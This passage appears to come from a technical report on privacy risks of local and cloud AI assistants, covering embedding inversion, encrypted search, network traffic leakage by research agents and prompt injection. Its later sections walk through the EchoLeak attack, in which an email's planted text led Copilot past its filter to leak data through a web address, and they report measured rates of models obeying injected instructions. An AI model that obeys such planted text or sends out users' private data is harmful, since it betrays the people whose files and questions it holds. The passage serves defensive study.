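- *D* is the number of days between the date when the publisher freezes the text and the date of release.
- *R* is the number of days between releases.
- *U* is the number of days between the user's updates.

In the worst case, the user updates just before a new release. The text they install is *D* + *R* days old, and they use it for another *U* days, so its age reaches *D* + *R* + *U* days. If the release and update schedules are unrelated, the average age is *D* + (*R* + *U*)/2 days.

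Suppose the publisher needs 5 days to prepare a release and puts one out every 30 days. A user who also updates every 30 days has text that is at most 65 days old and 35 days old on average. If the user updates once a year, the maximum age is 400 days. Updating every day reduces it to 36 days, and reducing it further would require the publisher to release copies more often.

This matters more for facts that change quickly. Suppose a type of fact, such as who runs a company, changes at random about once every five years. The chance that such a fact has changed in the past 65 days is 1 − e^(−65/1,825), or about 3.5%. For a model whose knowledge is two years old, the chance is about 33%. A regularly updated copy would therefore eliminate most outdated facts of this kind, provided the articles themselves are current. It would not help with a footballer's transfer last week or a new warning on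 a drug label.

A stored copy also has one known date, whereas a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. The software can show that date beside each answer and include it in the model's input, so the model can flag questions that need newer information. But if an article contains a false claim when the publisher makes the copy, the user keeps that claim until the next update, even if editors correct the live page within minutes.

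### Sending an embedding instead of the question

When the local collection is not enough, Zerhoudi and colleagues propose that the user's computer, with the user's consent, send only the question's embedding to a remote index. They tested this on 285 sensitive legal and clinical queries. The embeddings kept 99.9% of the ranking quality of the original text, and they report that none of the 708 sensitive names and other details could be recovered from the embeddings. Masking names and rewriting the queries reduced ranking quality by 24%, and 61% of the sensitive details still left the device.

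The 99.9% is not surprising, because an index of this kind would turn the question into an embedding anyway. The method moves that step to the user's computer. It works only with a remote index that accepts embeddings from the same model.

The privacy result is much less secure. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker can often reconstruct a text from its embedding. Their method, Vec2Text, works by repeated correction:

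1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the result with the target embedding.
3. A second language model uses the difference to revise the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, keeping the candidates whose embeddings come closest to the target.

Vec2Text recovered 92% of Wikipedia extracts word for word from embeddings made with GTR-base, a model that anyone can download. The extracts were 32 word fragments long, or roughly two dozen words. The first guess was never exactly right, but Vec2Text reached 92% after 50 rounds of correction with several candidates in each round. With an OpenAI embedding model and passages from the web, it recovered 61% of short texts exactly. The rate fell to 8% for passages averaging about 81 fragments, although most of the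 individual words were still right. Vec2Text also recovered 89% of the full names from embeddings of short extracts from clinical notes, in which earlier researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and recovered some passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. It also confirmed that the attack is weaker on longer texts, but this does little to protect search queries, which are short.

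*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a detailed search query. With only five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts from a newer OpenAI embedding model, ignoring capital letters. Many health questions follow set patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of…", which may make them easier to guess. Training the attack took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a search company could easily afford.

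Both tests used embeddings longer than the 384 numbers in Zerhoudi and colleagues' system, so the recovery rates may not be exactly the same for that system. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider sending such an embedding much less risky than sending the text, but not risk-free, and call the size of the risk an open problem. The survey in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that reconstruction attacks need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. The operator of a remote index used the same model to build the index, so it has the access needed for such an attack.

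Attackers can now reconstruct text from embeddings without training a new decoder for each embedding model, using the method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025). On one embedding model, its reconstructions scored about 50 out of 100 for overlap with the original words, which is far from exact but could be enough to reveal a diagnosis. Someone who steals a database of embeddings can also infer sensitive attributes of the texts without knowing which model produced them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by translating embeddings from one model's format to another's without access to the original model.

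One possible defence is to add a little random noise to each embedding. At one noise level, Morris and colleagues found that search quality fell by 2%, while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. But the attack they tested did not account for the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first learns to remove the noise, using only noisy embeddings, which suggests that simple noise may not be enough. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number in the embedding to 8 bits also weakened Vec2Text while preserving search quality, but an attacker who trained on rounded embeddings might overcome that too.

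Even if nobody could decode the embedding, the server's operator would still learn a lot about the query from its results. The server has to find the matching documents, so the operator can see which ones ranked highest. If those are pages about lithium and tremor, the operator can guess the question.

### Searching under encryption

Cryptography can hide both the query and the matching documents from the server. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine whose servers process an encrypted query without decrypting it. The engine uses a limited form of homomorphic encryption that allows only addition and multiplication by known numbers. These operations are enough to compare embeddings, and the limited form is much faster than the general one.

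Before the first search, the user's computer downloads the embedding model and a list of clusters, which are groups of web pages on similar topics. For each search, it computes the query's embedding and picks the nearest cluster. It must then get the scores for the pages in that cluster without revealing which cluster it chose.

Suppose that there are *C* clusters and that each embedding has *d* numbers. The user's computer makes a list of *C* × *d* zeros, puts the query's embedding *q* in the block that belongs to the chosen cluster, and encrypts the whole list. The server lays out its page embeddings in rows, with one page from each cluster in each row, and multiplies every row by the encrypted list. All the blocks of zeros contribute nothing, so the result for each row is the score of the page from the chosen cluster:

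0 + … + (*q* · page from the chosen cluster) + … + 0

An encrypted zero looks like any other encrypted number, so the server cannot determine which cluster produced the scores. The user's computer decrypts the scores, picks the best pages and fetches their addresses through a similar private procedure.

The server has to include every page in the calculation, since skipping some would show that the user was not interested in them. Private search therefore takes a lot of computation and traffic. A search of 360 million web pages took 145 seconds of processor time, shared among 45 servers, and the user waited 2.7 seconds. It used 56.9 MiB of traffic (about 60 megabytes), three quarters of it before the user typed the query. Henzinger and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.003 per search. They calculated that a search of 8 billion documents would need about 1,900 seconds of processor time and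 140 MiB of traffic.

Tiptoe's results are worse than those of the best search methods without privacy protection. On a standard test, it put the best result in position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a leading method. It handles topics such as "knee pain" fairly well but does badly on exact strings such as addresses and phone numbers.

A user could also download Tiptoe's entire 48 GiB index and search it locally. The download takes as much traffic as about 860 private searches, which someone who makes 20 searches a day would reach in six weeks. By then, the index would be six weeks old. It also contains embeddings and addresses, not the pages themselves.

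Tiptoe shares this last limitation, which is serious for an assistant. The search is private, but opening a result is an ordinary web request and can reveal what the query was about. Walters and colleagues found that models gave fewer stale answers when they opened a page, so an assistant would often have to give up some of that privacy to provide current answers. Tiptoe also doesn't hide when or how often a user searches, and a dishonest server can return false results.

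### Newer systems and what they give up

*A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared Tiptoe with three other encrypted schemes on the same computer. With 100,000 passages, Tiptoe took about 190 times as long as an unprotected search and found at most 28% of the ten nearest passages. One reason is that it searches a single cluster, which on average contained only 44% of those ten. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Tiptoe because the researchers turned off two features that improve its results so that every scheme would use the same clusters.

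EMVP, the fastest scheme that fully encrypts the data, answered 12 queries a second on 8.8 million passages and found about 90% of the passages nearest to each query. That is only four times slower than an unprotected search, but EMVP reveals to the server which clusters each query concerns, and at around 90% accuracy each search sends 126 megabytes back to the user. The comparison also assumes that the user owns the collection and uploads it in encrypted form. EMVP could therefore help someone whose files no longer fit on a laptop, but it can't search the web.

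Other systems make searching a public collection more efficient. *Wally* (2024) handles many users' searches together, so that the searches help to hide one another. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PACMANN, which finds better results than Tiptoe by following links between similar documents. For 100 million embeddings, though, each user must download 59.6 gigabytes at the start and exchange another 399 megabytes after every query.

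Hua and colleagues' own system is for private collections, such as a medical publisher's database. The user's computer first sends a short, randomised code, which the server uses to pick several hundred to a few thousand candidate documents. The server runs the computationally heavy encrypted comparison only on these. The user's computer then opens the few documents it wants, without revealing which ones or gaining access to the rest. On 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, this added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time a 32-billion-parameter model took to produce a short answer. The test used a 10-gigabit connection, much faster than most homes have.

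The faster search is less private because the code narrows down the subject. The randomisation makes queries with similar meanings hard to tell apart, but not queries on different topics. A parameter called *ε* sets the strength of the guarantee. For two very similar queries, one may be up to e^*ε* times more likely than the other to produce a given code, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. In one comparison of ways to add the randomness, Hua and colleagues set *ε* to 16, which permits a ratio of almost nine million. That guarantee is weak, so users would have to rely more on the finding that the codes resisted the attacks the researchers tried. The owner of such a database could probably tell that the lithium question concerned psychiatric medicines, but might not be able to tell that it was about a tremor.

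## Local research agents: what their network traffic reveals

Encrypting a search query does not hide the pages an assistant opens afterwards. An observer may learn little from one visit, but some assistants open dozens of sites for a single question. A research agent splits a question into smaller ones, searches, reads the pages it finds, searches again for whatever is missing and writes a report with citations. Several free agents, such as GPT Researcher, can work with a language model running on the user's own computer. This appeals to people who want to research an illness or a legal dispute without telling a cloud provider.

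In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst showed that a research agent's traffic can reveal much of the question, even when the model runs locally and every connection is encrypted. They report that agents visit 70 to 140 domains (site names such as unicef.org) in a short burst for each question. GPT Researcher averaged 65 to 78, depending on the set of questions. The figure of 140 seems to come from another agent, AutoGen, whose count includes advertising and tracking domains and may cover more than one question.

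### What an observer on the network sees

The observer could be an internet provider, an employer or whoever runs a university's network. Before a computer opens a site, it looks up the site's numerical address through a directory service called DNS, often without encryption. It then starts an encrypted connection, but the opening message usually includes the site's name in readable form, because one server may host many sites. The observer can record these names, the order and timing of the visits, and the amount of data in each transfer.

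The observer cannot see which page the agent opened on a site, the page's contents, the agent's search queries or the user's question. For the lithium question, the record might show visits to the websites of a bipolar disorder charity, a medicines regulator and a neurology clinic within the same minute. A person would visit fewer sites and take longer, so the agent's burst of visits is easy to pick out from a household's other traffic.

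### From a list of domains to a question

The attack has two stages. First, the observer runs a similar agent on sample questions from public collections and records the domains it visits. Then the observer collects the domains a real user's agent visits, removes known advertising services and very small transfers, and gives the list to a language model along with five of the sample lists and their questions. The model writes the question that probably produced the user's list.

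One of the sample lists includes UNICEF, a Hong Kong children's charity and a US government library of medical research. The question that produced this list was about the normal development of babies in East Asian countries. The model made fairly good guesses with no examples, and showing it five sample pairs generally worked better than training it further on them, so an observer needs little preparation.

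Jeong and colleagues wanted to measure whether a guessed question would lead an agent to do the same work as the original question, even if the wording differed. They had GPT-4 reduce both questions to a goal, a type of source and a topic, then score the match from 0 to 1 in four respects. The table gives the average scores for 20 test questions researched by GPT Researcher.

| What the score compares | Average |
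|---|---|
| The user's goal, such as learning or comparing | 0.770 |
| The type of source, such as health databases or travel agencies | 0.735 |
| The topic itself | 0.520 |
| How specific the topic is, such as "Italy" or "Rome" | 0.640 |

The study's claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts comes from the first two rows. That figure is not the share of questions, or of their words, that the observer recovered. A guess could score well on both rows by showing that the user wanted to compare treatments on medical sites, even if it named the wrong disease. When a language model judged directly whether the guess described the same task, the average score was only 0.415. On that scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same general topic with important differences, and 0.1 to 0.4 means a loose connection.

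A typical guess therefore captures the subject area better than it captures the exact question. Someone researching depression or a pregnancy may want to keep the subject itself private.

The result also depends on the agent and the questions. On another question set, the scores for goal and source type fell to 0.585 and 0.615. With AutoGen, they were 0.565 and 0.625. AutoGen's record was closer to real network traffic because it included advertisements and trackers, whereas the researchers took GPT Researcher's domains from the agent's own log. Switching GPT Researcher from commercial to open-weight models made almost no difference, with scores of 0.735 and 0.745. A local model offers no protection here, because the sites the agent visits reveal the question.

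Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, later tried the same attack on other agents. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the attack finds most of the true items and makes few false guesses. The attack identified the broad subject of single questions with an F1 of 0.73, but scored only 0.08 on conversations with several turns. Liang and colleagues had to adapt the attack to their own test, which may have weakened it.

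### Personal traits from a week of questions

Internet providers can watch the same household's traffic for years. To test what repeated observation reveals, Jeong and colleagues used fictional people with 32 traits each, including age, income, religion and political views. For each person, a language model wrote 21 to 35 questions, spread over seven sessions, and included hints about five of the traits. AutoGen researched the questions, and another model tried to guess all 32 traits from the domains AutoGen visited.

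The researchers counted a trait as accurately inferred if the guess scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. After three sessions, most people had 6 to 10 traits accurately inferred. After seven, most had 12 to 14, and the highest count was 19.

Some of these traits are easy to guess without any traffic. The model scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on military service, but most American adults have insurance and are not veterans, so always guessing the most common answer would also score well. Political views, which scored between 0.66 and 0.70, are harder to guess this way. The five hinted traits generally scored higher than the others, and real users may not supply such convenient hints. But an internet provider can observe far more than seven sessions.

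### Seeing only part of the traffic

Many websites share the servers of large delivery networks, which can hide some domains from an observer. Jeong and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with different amounts of each list missing. They also had a language model rate how useful the agent's report was at each level.

| Share of domains visible | User's goal | Type of source | Same task | Report rating |
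|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.415 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 8.50 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.225 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.185 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.095 | 7.65 |

Hiding 60% of the domains barely affected the scores for goal and source type. With 2% visible, the observer had one or two domains and almost never identified the task, but still scored 0.345 and 0.410 in the first two columns. Vague guesses evidently earn some credit, which is another reason not to take a score of 0.73 to mean that the observer recovered 73% of the secret information.

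The last column shows that the reports were about as good with a tenth of the domains as with all of them. This suggests that an agent could reveal less by visiting far fewer sites, with almost no loss to the user.

Some observers, such as an employer whose security software decrypts staff traffic, can read full page addresses as well as domains. Using full addresses raised the score for identifying the task to 0.600. Adding the timing of visits to the domains did not consistently improve the score.

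### Decoys, VPNs and cloud agents

The attack assumes that the observer sees the whole session and that the user isn't using a VPN, Tor or encrypted DNS. A VPN sends all traffic through another company's server, and Tor passes it through several volunteers' computers. Encrypted DNS hides the request for a site's address, but the opening message of the connection still includes the site's name in readable form unless the browser and the site encrypt that too.

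Jeong and colleagues tested decoys as a defence for people without such protection. The agent researches invented questions along with each real one, but shows the user only the real report. A question about helping a depressed friend might run alongside one comparing yoga and meditation for sleep. With five decoys, the score for the user's goal fell from 0.770 to 0.565, and the score for identifying the task fell from 0.415 to 0.175.

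The researchers report that their defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average, which matches the average fall across all six measures with five decoys. The quality of the real report does not suffer, but the agent has to do six research jobs instead of one, which would be slow on a laptop. The researchers only partly measured how much extra time and data this takes.

Decoys did less to hide personal traits, even when the system wrote the decoys for an imaginary person with conflicting traits. The median accuracy of the observer's guesses fell by 24% for work-related traits and 8% for demographic traits, but did not fall for habits and lifestyle.

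Another defence is to avoid sites whose domains reveal the topic of the question. The agent can instead use its model's own knowledge or a broad site such as Wikipedia, whose domain reveals little. Searching a copy of Wikipedia on the user's computer would create no network traffic.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that only VPNs and similar network-level protections are robust. A VPN hides the domains from the internet provider, but the VPN's operator can see them. Some information may still reach the internet provider. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) notes that many studies have found the sizes and timing of data packets are often enough to infer which site someone is visiting through an encrypted or anonymised channel.

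Unlike a local agent, a cloud agent browses from the provider's servers, so someone monitoring the user's local network can see the connection to the provider but not the sites the agent visits. The provider, however, can read the full question. An employee who wants to keep a question from an employer may be better off using a cloud agent on the office network, while someone worried about the provider's records would prefer a local agent with a VPN.

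*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that even encrypted traffic to the provider shows recognisable patterns in volume and timing, which differ between agents and tasks. With this method, Liang and colleagues correctly categorised 43% of single questions, but only 16% of questions from longer conversations.

### What the search queries contain

The search company can read the queries themselves, which the network operator cannot. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the assistants searched, Claude sent an average of 1.8 queries per message and Grok sent 4.6, with the other two in between. Nearly all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words, but people typically type only two to four.

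The extra words often come from earlier in the conversation. In the first round of searching, the researchers could trace about 30% of the query terms to the user's latest message and about 80% to the conversation history, with some overlap. Later queries added more exact dates, places and names. A detail the user mentioned an hour earlier can therefore appear in a search about something else. The researchers studied cloud assistants, but a local assistant also has to turn a conversation into queries.

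Query text can travel beyond the search company as well. In 2025 the consultants Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić found what looked like ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. Website owners use this tool to see which Google searches led to their sites. TechSpot reports that some ChatGPT sessions had sent users' prompts to Google with the address of an OpenAI page at the front. Google split the address into words such as "openai" and "index", and sites that ranked highly for those words saw the prompts in their reports. OpenAI said that it had fixed an error and that only a small number of queries had leaked, but gave no figure, according to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?*

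*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider can learn from an agent's web queries alone. Most of its 1,001 tasks require an agent to combine an invented company's private documents with web pages. A second language model saw only the web queries, in order, and tried to infer facts contained in the private documents. In one example, an agent searches for the growth in a grocer's online traffic in 2020, then for something else that involves the figure 15%. The sequence suggests that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%, though no single query contains that fact.

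The table covers four models that people can run on their own hardware. A leak means the outsider got at least one private fact fully or partly right. The researchers ran each model with its normal instructions and again with a warning that its queries could reveal private information.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | With warning | Tasks solved | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
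| Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

The warning worked well for Gemma, which already leaked least, but the other three models still leaked in at least a quarter of tasks. It mainly made the models search less often, rather than changing what they wrote. A stricter measure counts only cases where the outsider correctly stated a private fact without being asked about it. This happened in 14.6% of tasks for gpt-oss-20b with normal instructions.

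These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The researchers chose web questions likely to make an agent put private details in its queries, and their outsider saw every query. Some of the leaks were also avoidable. For example, Qwen3-4B searched the web for the invented company's password policy, although only the private documents could contain the answer.

A simple filter on the user's side removed most of the leaks. It recorded the company's name and other named details that the agent read in the private documents, then deleted them from the agent's web queries. With the filter, Qwen3-4B leaked information in 11.6% of tasks, down from 34.0%, and solved the same share of tasks as before. Deleting every named detail, including those from public sources, cut leaks to 3.8% but also reduced the share of tasks solved to 42.5%.

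Training the model to avoid revealing queries worked better still. When Gurung and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B only for finding the right documents, it solved 59.3% of tasks but leaked in 51.8%, partly because it searched more. When they also penalised revealing queries, it solved 58.1% and leaked in 6.5%. The retrained model searched for "password policy changes" in healthcare IT systems in general, whereas the original had named the company. Adding the simple filter reduced leaks to 2.0%. The measured leak rate depends on which model checks the queries, however. On a sample of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 14.3% of the retrained model's tasks, about twice as many as the researchers' usual model found.

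Removing names is less useful when the sensitive detail is the subject of the question. *Need to Know* (2026) tests a local model that removes needless private details from a question before sending it to a larger remote model. With a local model of 7 billion parameters, medical answers scored 47.3 without the remote model's help and 62.0 when the remote model received the rewritten question. A more cautious method leaked less but often removed facts that the remote model needed, because the sensitive and essential parts of a medical question overlap. In the lithium question, for example, a rewriter can remove the user's age or employer but not the mention of lithium. Hiding the whole query from the search company requires a private search protocol such as Tiptoe.

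### What websites learn from an agent's choices

A website's operator can see both what an agent types into the search box and what it clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented customers whose messages mixed relevant and irrelevant details. A customer who needed glucose test strips for diabetes might also mention a recent divorce. The agents often revealed the irrelevant details by typing them or by clicking on filters and products that matched them.

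Roh and colleagues emphasise that clicks revealed five times as much as text, but this ratio comes from one agent on Amazon. That agent disclosed irrelevant details outright 905 times through its actions and 182 times in text. Including details that a website could infer, the totals are 950 and 507, less than two to one. On eBay, the same agent disclosed more in text than through its actions. Actions leak details that a filter on text would miss, but their share of the leaks varies widely.

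In a small test with 13 customers, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosure from 58.9% to 86.0%. The researchers suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to that information. Removing the information before the agent started worked better. In most settings, this also helped the agent complete the purchase, raising success rates by up to 17.9 percentage points. A local model could remove irrelevant information before handing a task to a browsing agent.

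Shopping sites record such behaviour passively, but a website can also test a visiting agent on purpose. Liang and colleagues studied a site that offers the agent several links on different topics and records which one it follows. In their example, a user asks why flu can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis" on the next page. Each choice narrows down what the user asked, and with four links on each page, four choices in a row could distinguish 4⁴ = 256 topics.

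Across four agents and three language models, the attack recovered the concepts in users' questions with an F1 of 0.89 and facts about the users with an F1 of 0.80, using about six choices per question. When the researchers replaced the agents' real choices with random ones, the F1 for concepts fell to about 0.1, so the information came from the choices. The attack requires the operator to get a link onto a page that the agent will read.

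Four existing defences for agents lowered these scores by no more than 0.03. They are meant to stop injected text from making an assistant send out private data, so they check for malicious instructions, actions unrelated to the user's task or private data in outgoing messages. Here the agent follows a relevant link, and its request contains nothing private.

Liang and colleagues propose that the agent download every page linked from the one it is reading, whatever the user asked, and then choose from the saved copies. If it needs something else, it mixes that request with randomly chosen ones. This cut the attacker's F1 to 0.39, both for questions and for personal facts. The attacker's list still contained about nine tenths of the true concepts, but only 29% of its entries were correct, down from 87%.

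The defence fetches the pages without extra language model computation, which suits a local assistant. Overall running time rose by about 30%, and the number of pages fetched more than quadrupled. The additional requests might also act as decoys against an internet provider, but every extra site the agent contacts receives the user's IP address.

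## EchoLeak: how retrieved text could make an assistant leak private data

An internet provider watching a research agent learns only from requests the agent would make anyway. Prompt injection gives an outsider more control, because text on a web page or in an email can lead an assistant to send out data the outsider chooses. Security researchers call the unauthorised sending of private data exfiltration. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025, shows how it can happen without the user clicking anything.

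Microsoft 365 Copilot is a cloud assistant for organisations that use Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, it retrieves matching passages from the emails, files and Teams chats that the employee can open. Only employees can use the assistant, but it may retrieve text written by outsiders, because anyone can email an employee.

### From an email to an outgoing request

Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, found the flaw. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the group's own account. In general terms, the attack worked like this:

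1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing text that would work as instructions to Copilot.
2. Some time later, the employee asked Copilot a question. The retrieval step picked out the email as relevant and put it into the model's input next to internal documents.
3. The model treated the email's text as instructions. It took sensitive information from its input and wrote it into a web address in its answer.
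4. The program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to open the email, but did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume the victim asks it something at least occasionally during normal work. Microsoft had installed a filter for injected instructions and restricted the sites that Copilot's window could contact, but the researchers found a way past both safeguards.

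According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's input at the time, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. The data an attacker could steal therefore depended partly on what the employee had asked about.

### Severity and repair

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, but Ravia knows of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack in the months before the fix.

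Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both judged that an attacker would need no account and no action from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data.

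Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft reported no exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed EchoLeak's exploitation status as "none" on 14 June 2025.

Microsoft could fix every customer's assistant at once because it runs as a cloud service. People who run a local assistant have to install updates themselves. If they built it from a model, a search tool and a file reader by different developers, there may be no single developer who can fix a flaw in how the parts work together.

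### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The software around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages into one long sequence of word fragments, usually with markers between the parts. Training makes the model more likely to follow text in some positions than in others, but the software can't make it treat a passage purely as information. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge how important an instruction is from where it came from. He also explains the three conditions for data theft discussed below.

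Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Reddy and Gujral point out that checking the format of the text doesn't help much either, because malicious instructions are written in ordinary language.

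Users also sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as a developer's guide to setting up a program. An attacker who can edit the guide can add a harmful step that looks like part of the setup. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *INFUSE* that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as preparation for the task and carried them out along with it. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of the runs under attack, so a user who checked only the result would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

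### From a research finding to ordinary web pages

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first described the problem in full in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They called it indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants text where the assistant will later read it, rather than talking to the assistant directly. They demonstrated data theft and other attacks on systems already in use.

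Willison lists 14 products in which researchers showed similar data leaks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and the Claude app for iPhones. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, which is hard to reconcile with this list. They are right that there had been no confirmed theft from a real victim, but there was none with EchoLeak either. EchoLeak was new mainly because it worked without a click or any other specific action by the user.

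Developers fixed almost all of these products promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. The models could still follow injected text, so researchers found other routes. In a later attack called ShadowLeak, an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to collect private information from a connected Gmail account and send it out. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported new data-theft attacks on Grok and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Grok was still leaking data roughly two months after its developer learned of the problem.

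Injected text now also appears outside laboratories. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This is a minimum, because the search would miss unfamiliar wording and other languages. Most of the injections they classified were not attempts at theft. Many site owners wanted to keep their text out of AI training or detect automated visitors, and others wanted assistants to praise their page.

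Requests for private data can come from well-known companies too. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop prompting visiting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts had been part of its measures against abuse. An assistant running on the user's own computer has more local data that could leak than one in the cloud.

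### The lethal trifecta in four configurations

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The table applies it to the four configurations from the earlier lithium example.

| Configuration | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
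| Local model, no network | The conversation | Only what the user pastes in | None |
| Local model with the user's files, no network | The conversation and the files | Emails, attachments and downloads | None while offline |
| Local model with web lookup | The conversation and any files it can open | Snippets and web pages | Search queries and page requests |
| Cloud model with web lookup | The conversation, stored memories and attached files | Snippets, web pages and some attachments | Requests from the provider's servers |

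Without a network connection, the attacker would not receive the user's hospital letters. A malicious attachment could still make a local model misreport a blood-test result, or delete files if the assistant has permission.

An assistant with access to both files and web lookup meets all three conditions. A page about lithium could contain text that leads the model to open a hospital letter and put part of it into the next search query or page request. The attacker doesn't need to break into the computer, because the assistant already has permission to read the letter and use the network. Running the model locally keeps the data from a cloud provider but doesn't stop this attack. Even an assistant without access to files could leak a diagnosis mentioned in the conversation.

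Cutting the network connection blocks the usual route for leaking data, provided the whole program is cut off. In EchoLeak, the data left through the software that displayed the answer, so the model didn't need a search tool. A local assistant with lookup switched off could have the same weakness if its chat window loads images or other content from the web. Data can also leak later, for instance when the user reconnects and clicks a link in an old answer.

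A user who needs both private files and current information can use two separate sessions, one that searches the web without access to the files and another that reads the files with the network off. The user can copy a drug warning, for example, from the first session into the second, where an instruction hidden in the text would have no network connection for sending out private data. This is less convenient than using one session for everything, and the user must make sure the two don't share a history. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also limits how data can leave, but it does so by disabling live browsing.

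Asking the user to approve each request is a weaker protection. It works only if the user sees the full query or web address and can recognise private data in it, which is hard when the address is long or the user has already reviewed many requests. Neither approval nor separate sessions would stop a page from misleading the model with false claims.

### Is a local model easier to mislead?

Researchers measure how susceptible a model is to planted instructions by putting them in material it has to read and counting how often it follows them. Three experiments from 2026 included models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

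In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models write industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and customs records, from source files. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing a program or organising files, and planted instructions in places such as files, file names and program output. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 of the injections they had found online.

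| Task | Open-weight models up to 8 billion parameters | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing industrial documents | 84–90% | 11–56% |
| Working at a command line | 10–30% | 8–42% |
| Summarising web pages | 4.2% | 0.6% |

The first two rows show the range across models, and the last shows an average for each group. The command-line range leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose 3.2% rate came from runs that a spending limit cut short. Rates in different rows can't be compared, because the injections ranged from purpose-built attacks to pranks by website owners.

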